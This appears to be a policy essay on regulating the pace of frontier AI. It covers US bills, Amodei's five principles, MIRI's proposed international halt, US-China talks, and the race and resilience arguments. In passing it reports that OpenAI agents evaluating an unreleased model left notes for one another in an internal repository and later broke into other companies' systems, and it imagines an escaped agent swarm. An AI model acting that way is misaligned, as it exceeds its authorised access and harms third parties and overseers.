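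Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The review could delay a product, but it would do little to slow frontier development if the company can meanwhile use the unreleased model to build a better one.

The SAFE AI Act addresses this problem. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers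 liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Its sponsors are two Democrats and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

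The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) objects that the list of traits already describes existing models. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress.

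| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports on models and incidents | None directly |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed, not passed | Independent evaluation | Government can block a dangerous model |
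| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December, not passed | Government approval before release | Delays releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and binding standards, including for internal use | Regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September, not passed | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Stops advanced development |

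Even the SAFE AI Act leaves it to CAISI to decide whether to set a speed limit, and CAISI could choose not to if its leaders dislike slowdowns.

Congress has also moved away from overriding state AI laws. A House draft in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators still wanted to override state AI laws in September, in return for a duty of care on AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. None of the three detailed bills of December would override a stronger state law. A weak federal statute that displaced SB 53 and RAISE could have left holdouts with fewer duties than they have now.

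### Amodei's five principles for legislation

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In June he had asked for rules similar to those for aircraft, with mandatory tests for models above a compute threshold and government power to block unsafe ones. The new proposal also covers what companies do before release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

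1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block releases, internal use and training itself, through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.
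3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** When a company trains a significantly more capable model, it waits before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified agency extend the period considerably.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reach certain levels of capability, the law blocks further training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

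The fourth principle is the most concrete. Amodei accepts that AI already does much routine work in AI research, but he wants to stop short of models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Amodei describes as an experiment. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest.

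A waiting period may delay advanced AI by only a few months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians from wide distributions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

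Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting produces about 2.6 days of delay when the wait lasts 14 days and 2.1 days when it lasts 60. If that ratio keeps falling as the wait gets longer, a one-year delay would require a wait of more than about 170 days. The agency's power to extend the waiting period may therefore matter more than the length set in the statute.

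The fifth principle leaves more to judgement, because someone has to decide whether a gain in safety matches a gain in capability. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Two weeks before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew how pacing would work, and warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed version if nobody developed a better one.

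The whole outline assumes, as Amodei writes, that with the right choices the risks of AI can become very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that he has to believe it because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful operation and moderate caution are enough. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this also draws them into a faster race towards superintelligence, while the practices they copy remain "woefully inadequate". On this view, a law that made every company as careful as Anthropic would solve the holdout problem but leave the larger danger in place.

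However, Mowshowitz agrees with much of the legal design. Both men want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and both want developers to be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. Liability applies to holdouts without the need for a new agency. But it compensates people only after the harm is done, which is little use if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

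### Thresholds and internal use

A law can miss a domestic developer whose model falls below its threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53's threshold would not capture DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and to prompts that bypass safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An American company with equally efficient methods would also fall below the threshold. California will review the thresholds in an annual report starting in 2027. Legislators could also base some duties on measured capability, but nobody can measure a model before it exists, so a rule about training still needs an advance indicator such as computation. It would probably be most workable to use both, with computation triggering the duties before training and test results triggering those before release.

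Revenue is a poorer guide to danger than spending on training. A well-funded start-up can train a frontier model years before its annual revenue reaches $500 million, and until then California law imposes only the lighter duties on it. A federal law could base its threshold on training spending instead.

Internal use is harder to police than a release because regulators cannot see what happens on a company's own servers. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the summer's hacking incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Rules that apply only at release would have come too late. SB 53 requires large developers to assess such risks, but lets them do the assessment themselves. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's principles would require outside testing before internal use, and embedded evaluators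 could notice if a company skipped it.

### Delay and the veto

Congress is slow to pass AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that they will try to regulate AI and that the Trump administration will veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

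Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, so the government could stop a plainly dangerous model while it was still writing its standards. This partly answers the objection about delay, but the government could not use such orders to manage the ordinary pace of the industry.

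States have moved faster. California's Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the law took effect less than four months later. It moved quickly partly because it required little; its stricter predecessor had been vetoed a year earlier.

### Who writes the rules

The companies that a frontier law would bind know the most about the technology and can afford the most lobbyists. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for much more. The draft may be the better guide to what a company seeks when it does not expect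 the public to read the text.

Large companies can also afford audits and paperwork more easily than small ones, so a strict law may protect the large ones from competition. Legislators usually respond by exempting small developers, as SB 53 and the original FRONTIER Act do in different ways. However, each exemption reopens the threshold gap because it leaves some developers with fewer constraints.

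Outside expertise would help, but the field is small and people move between employers. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic and that one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. This turnover suggests that a regulator will have to pay well to keep evaluators who can judge a frontier model for themselves, though it doesn't show that anyone slanted their advice. Published rules and a right of appeal would also make favouritism easier to detect, but the August framework offers smaller companies neither.

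### Moving out of reach

A developer that moved its offices out of California but still sold to Californians would probably keep its duties under SB 53, because the law defines a developer by what it has trained. Legislators can't dismiss the threat of such a move, since Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas over an unrelated state law. States have some freedom to make rules that affect companies based elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

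A developer could not avoid a federal law by moving to another state. Moving abroad would be expensive for an established laboratory, which would have to persuade its researchers to emigrate, find new data centres and obtain advanced chips under American export controls. The United States could also apply the same rules to foreign developers that sell to American customers, much as the European Union already imposes duties on foreign developers that sell there. The founders of a new company have less to leave behind and could start in a country with looser rules.

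## The case for an international agreement first

A new company can avoid a strict American law by starting abroad, where some developers, such as Moonshot, are already based. Supporters of an international agreement conclude that neither a company pact nor a domestic law can restrain every outsider, and that both are useful mainly as preparation for an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. Companies can learn through a pact which safety tests work, while a law can give a government the inspectors and information it would need to keep its side of an agreement.

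### What the employees asked for

Many people inside the leading companies share at least part of this view. In their letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), they warned that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to help prepare, with other countries, ways to slow development if necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

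A first-day copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) reports a total of 1,324 by 2 August. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. A rough tally reproduced by thezvi puts the signers at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. thezvi also notes that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Senior researchers signed more readily than their colleagues. All these companies are American-owned, so the letter doesn't show what researchers in Beijing think.

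The signers think competition puts a cautious country at a disadvantage, as it does a cautious company, because a government that restrains its own developers may lose the lead to another country. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone, so survival depends on coordination. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, would start with more domestic transparency about training and internal use, but thinks this would not solve the problem of an international race.

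Companies can stop alone for a short time. Altman said the hacking incident in July forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. But OpenAI was dealing with an emergency of its own making, and a delay of a few weeks sets a company back far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. The signers' claim is about long, deliberate restraint, which no frontier company has tried without its rivals.

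### How states can reach outsiders

A government that joins an international agreement must bind its own companies. Washington would have to restrain Meta whether or not Meta approved, and Beijing would have to restrain Moonshot, which no American pact or statute can do. Congress would probably still have to pass a law to carry out the American side, and a formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

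Some countries will refuse to join. Members can discourage refusal by restricting trade with those countries, and they can protect early joiners by agreeing that nobody's obligations start until enough states have signed up.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and aerosol cans that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986 had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Economic Community, which together accounted for about 82 per cent of that consumption.

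Members then had a year to stop importing CFCs from non-members. They later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and from 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to non-members as well. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing it already met the same limits.

In 1990, a country that exported refrigerators could stay outside the Montreal Protocol, keep using cheap CFCs and undercut its competitors, as long as few of its customers belonged. Once most of them had joined, staying outside meant losing their business. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the protocol's trade rules made membership self-reinforcing, because each country that joined gave the next one more reason to follow.

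Money also helped bring countries in. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs, having already given those countries ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. It is hard to tell how much the trade rules and the fund each contributed to their decisions. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

An AI agreement would have a harder time, for several reasons:

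- **The United States gained from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone.** Barrett reports an official American estimate that the benefits would exceed the costs many times over without anyone else's help. Trump thinks of AI as a contest, and said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.
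- **Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs.** An AI company that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell in its place.
- **Anyone can sample the air.** In 2018 scientists reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and a year later another team traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Large training runs use a great deal of electricity, but they leave no trace in the atmosphere that foreign scientists can measure.
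- **Customs officers can stop a refrigerator.** They can do little about a file of model weights that anyone can download. Trade restrictions would have to apply mainly to chips and the machines that make them.

Setting the condition for an agreement to take effect is also harder for AI. An agreement without both the United States and China would be worth little, so each would have a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later neither the United States nor China has done so.

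### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further than pacing. They want governments to stop the advance of general AI capabilities until they can be confident that it is safe to resume, possibly decades later. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. He called the employees' letter decent but too soft, and objected that "security measures" would be futile once AI was improving itself in earnest.

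They think both the United States and China have to take part. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore try to bring every country into the agreement, which they would run through an executive council that could admit other states.

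**Limits on training.** The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so both runs were over the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

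**Limits on research.** A cap on computation would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the upper limit could match one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computation. The agreement would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify, while allowing narrower uses such as self-driving cars. Its designers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

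To verify an agreement, Scher and colleagues would not rely on voluntary declarations, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and officials would track new chips from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would also interview researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work.

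If each chip performs a quadrillion operations a second, a cluster of sixteen, just within that limit, could pass the lower training limit in about a week but would need to run continuously for about two years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore evade the approval rule in an ordinary office. Breaking the outright ban would take either that long or many more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

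**States that refuse.** Members would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that did not. They could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means, as countries have sometimes done to stop illicit weapons programmes. This might work against a small state with few chips, but it would be far more dangerous against a nuclear power. The coalition would have no comparable way to restrain the United States or China if either left.

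Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the halt, people would forgo useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could expose sensitive information. Governments could abuse the power to watch data centres and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think a company that controlled superintelligence would pose a greater threat to freedom. They also concede that the halt might fail, because a country could run a secret project or use the chips it already has to race ahead before others could stop it.

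These drawbacks are easier to accept for someone who thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable and that a short pause may not be long enough to remove it. A government that expects AI to be manageable will see a large, certain loss in exchange for protection against a danger it doubts. The proposal also depends on acting early, because its rules are mostly about preventing training. If governments decide that dangerous models already exist, they would also need to control how those models are used, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. Since they wrote, OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies' systems.

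They also don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control negotiators usually have, and adding restrictions as political support grows. A government that would rather pace AI development than halt it could support the early steps.

### What Beijing wants

China's government says it wants international rules for AI, made mainly through the United Nations. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should become more aware of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). The previous day, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had signed an agreement to found the World Artificial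 Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years. Fortune (2026) reports that the American government leads a rival grouping, Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain and India.

China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He gave a fuller answer the next day, which Shao and Wu (2026) reported for Xinhua, the state news agency, in *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义*. Guo said that measures to prevent a loss of control must keep up with the technology, and pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. But he said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective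 solution alone, so all countries should take part in making one.

This is close to what the employees wrote in July. But Guo was talking about a broad framework that every country would help write, while Ball and the MIRI team would begin with two governments. Neither Guo's answers nor Xi's proposals include a limit on training or a promise to admit foreign inspectors, and an agreement like MIRI's would need both.

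The Chinese Commerce Ministry has used harsher language in a separate dispute. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, it rejected American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a normal technical practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. In the same statement, the ministry said China was willing to hold constructive talks about AI on equal terms.

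The third step of the plan in Amodei's essay is global coordination, but he also asks Washington to keep advanced chips from China and widen the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A supporter of both policies could answer that a government bargains better from a strong position. But the Montreal Protocol's trade bans gave outsiders a reason to join or meet its limits because the bans ended for any country that did. If American chip controls stay in place whatever China agrees to, they give China a reason to make its own chips but no incentive to sign.

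### Signs of movement

The US and Chinese governments have at least started talking. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, they formally set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and Beijing to AI. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs.

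If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could use a crisis channel to tell Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. But the channel would not require either country to slow AI development. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. AI developers will probably move too fast for diplomats to spend nine years negotiating limits.

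The agenda grew in November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That brief report does not describe the guardrails, and it adds that Washington had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

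Other governments want a wider agreement. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This would suit Beijing, which prefers the UN. Washington is less likely to support it, since Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects centralised control of AI by international bodies.

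In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 usually works by consensus and cannot punish members, so the compact would probably bind governments about as loosely as the White House accord binds companies.

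Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for such a bill in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A government might reasonably wait to avoid passing rules it soon has to rewrite. But if negotiations drag on, developers in Britain, including Google DeepMind in London, will have neither an international agreement nor a dedicated national law to obey.

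## The case for keeping pace and preparing defences

Talks with Beijing may take years and still produce no limits on Chinese developers. Some people conclude that the United States should not limit its own developers in the meantime, whether by company pact or by law. There are two different arguments for this view. The race argument is that restraint would give China the lead. The resilience argument is that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever the leading companies do, so effort should go into defences. Its best-known supporters accept a fair amount of regulation.

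### The race argument

The race argument has four premises:

1. Chinese developers will keep going at full speed if American ones slow down.
2. They will then overtake the American companies.
3. The country in front gains economic and military advantages that the other cannot easily win back.
4. Losing those advantages would be worse than the extra danger of developing AI quickly.

If all four premises are true, a limit on American developers does more harm than good, whether companies or Congress imposes it. But the argument applies only to rules that slow development, so someone who accepts every premise could still support a disclosure law such as SB 53.

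President Trump is the argument's most powerful supporter. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he conceded that AI needs some regulation but did not say what kind, and he suggested that winning would help address the risks.

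A day later Trump was harsher, calling the fear that AI will destroy the world a hoax (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). In posts quoted in Schwartz's *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, that only China was happy about a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that regulation could bankrupt the industry. On 24 September, before his summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

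In November Trump sounded more open to guardrails. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, and he was willing to work on them with Democrats, provided the guardrails did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He also said that China had no such restrictions, but China has regulated generative AI services for the public since August 2023 and requires security assessments for many of them. Those rules do not limit the pace of development.

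Ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" in place of "robust". The wording matters because Trump could still sign an American law if he opposes only globalist regulation, but he probably would not sign a strict one if he opposes robust regulation. Both articles report that he also rejected "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which favours the broader reading. He named no bill that he would block. Since September, Trump has become readier to admit that AI carries risks, but he has not accepted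 any limit on its development.

He is more willing to restrict foreign developers. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced American chips to data-centre customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could otherwise use them remotely. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) adds that Huang, who had done much to shape the White House's approach to China, is no longer Nvidia's chief executive. An alleged espionage scandal involving the company has encouraged members of Congress who want even stricter controls.

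Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, uses the race argument against Amodei's plan. Leavy thinks a country can win either by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy says China already leads in open weights, because people downloaded the Chinese Qwen models three billion times in six months and developing countries are coming to rely on Chinese AI. Amodei wants somebody to be able to withdraw a model after release, which is impossible with open weights. A slowdown would also delay American superintelligence.

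Two facts weaken the point about open weights. The law Amodei has since proposed would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and the download figure includes small models that anyone can run on a laptop. American companies could still compete for users of those small models.

Supporters of competition can also favour common rules. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls gain the United States only a few years and that it has to "out-build" China by investing in talent, computing power and infrastructure. Rostoum also wants the two countries to agree on testing standards, crisis hotlines and red lines for catastrophic capabilities, because a disaster in one could spread to the other.

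### Whether a lead keeps its holder safe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, belonged to OpenAI, not to a Chinese rival. If a more capable swarm escaped from an American laboratory, a lead of several months over Chinese laboratories would be no comfort. When a technology is unsafe, the country in the lead may simply be the first to have an accident with it.

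Trump's suggestion that winning would help with the risks could still be right if the winner used its lead to make AI safer. But this would probably mean putting researchers and computing power into safety work while rivals caught up a little, which a government could not do if it refused to let its lead shrink.

The fourth premise also depends heavily on how large the danger is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown would raise the chance of China taking the lead by 30 percentage points and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 3 points. Full speed is then the better choice only if the catastrophe would be less than ten times as bad as losing the lead. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax will say that a slowdown doesn't lower the risk at all, and on that view the race argument succeeds easily. Trump admitted in November that AI has "bad elements", so he now has to compare the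 two risks.

China might not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Amodei would keep the slowdown shorter than the American lead. *America First*, a Substack essay, points to a tension between the common claims that China will pass the United States and that Chinese models have advanced mainly by copying American ones. If the second claim is true, slowing American development might also slow Chinese development, even without a treaty.

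Export controls could make restraint at home less risky. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes lengthening the American lead by closing gaps in chip controls and protecting model weights from theft. They argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also accept part of the race argument, warning that rules for American companies alone could put those companies at a disadvantage.

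### The resilience argument

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, have made the fullest case for resilience, by which they mean the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They set out the underlying view of AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, and applied it to government controls in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

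1. Other developers, including hostile states, can match frontier capabilities within months.
2. Restricting the leading companies therefore buys only months, unless governments keep adding stricter controls.
3. Society can make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, even when the attackers have capable models.
4. Such defences work against everyone's models, including those of outsiders, so they deserve priority over restraint.

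Proponents defend the first premise by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to track, yet non-proliferation has still required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The core techniques of AI are widely known, and a model is easy to copy. The MIRI team would answer that advanced chips are the equivalent of uranium. This answer is more convincing for training, which needs many chips at once, than for using a model that someone else has already trained and released.

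The second premise is why Kapoor and Narayanan fear escalation. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit where researchers could travel. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the system, and a society that had relied on it would be badly prepared for those capabilities to spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan base the third premise partly on the history of computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that teenagers could once take down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power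 grids at real risk.

### What the defences would be

Fist and colleagues propose projects to carry out this general idea. For software, they suggest a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code before attackers exploit them. The effort would give people who defend critical infrastructure AI tools and free computing power. They also propose using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of errors.

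Biology is harder to defend. An attacker is held back mostly by missing knowledge, which AI can supply, while a defender is held back by factories and equipment, which take time to build. Fist and colleagues would therefore start now:

- Congress would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on looking for new pathogens in wastewater, travellers and patients.
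- The government would stockpile respirators and pay to keep spare vaccine and drug factories ready.

Each of these would help against an attack, whether it was planned with a Chinese model, an American model or no model. They would also reduce the need for restraint, because models could become more capable before a slowdown was necessary. Fist and colleagues suggest that the government might not have restricted Anthropic's Fable model if software had been more secure and experts could have patched it quickly.

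In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) treats resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national strategy.

### Resilience and regulation

Kapoor and Narayanan still support some regulation, including transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and they regret that the federal government has done so little about these. They also think testing models before release could be useful because it gives defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. They object mainly to measures that restrict companies before there is clear evidence of harm, that burden people who did not cause it, and that bypass the normal lawmaking process.

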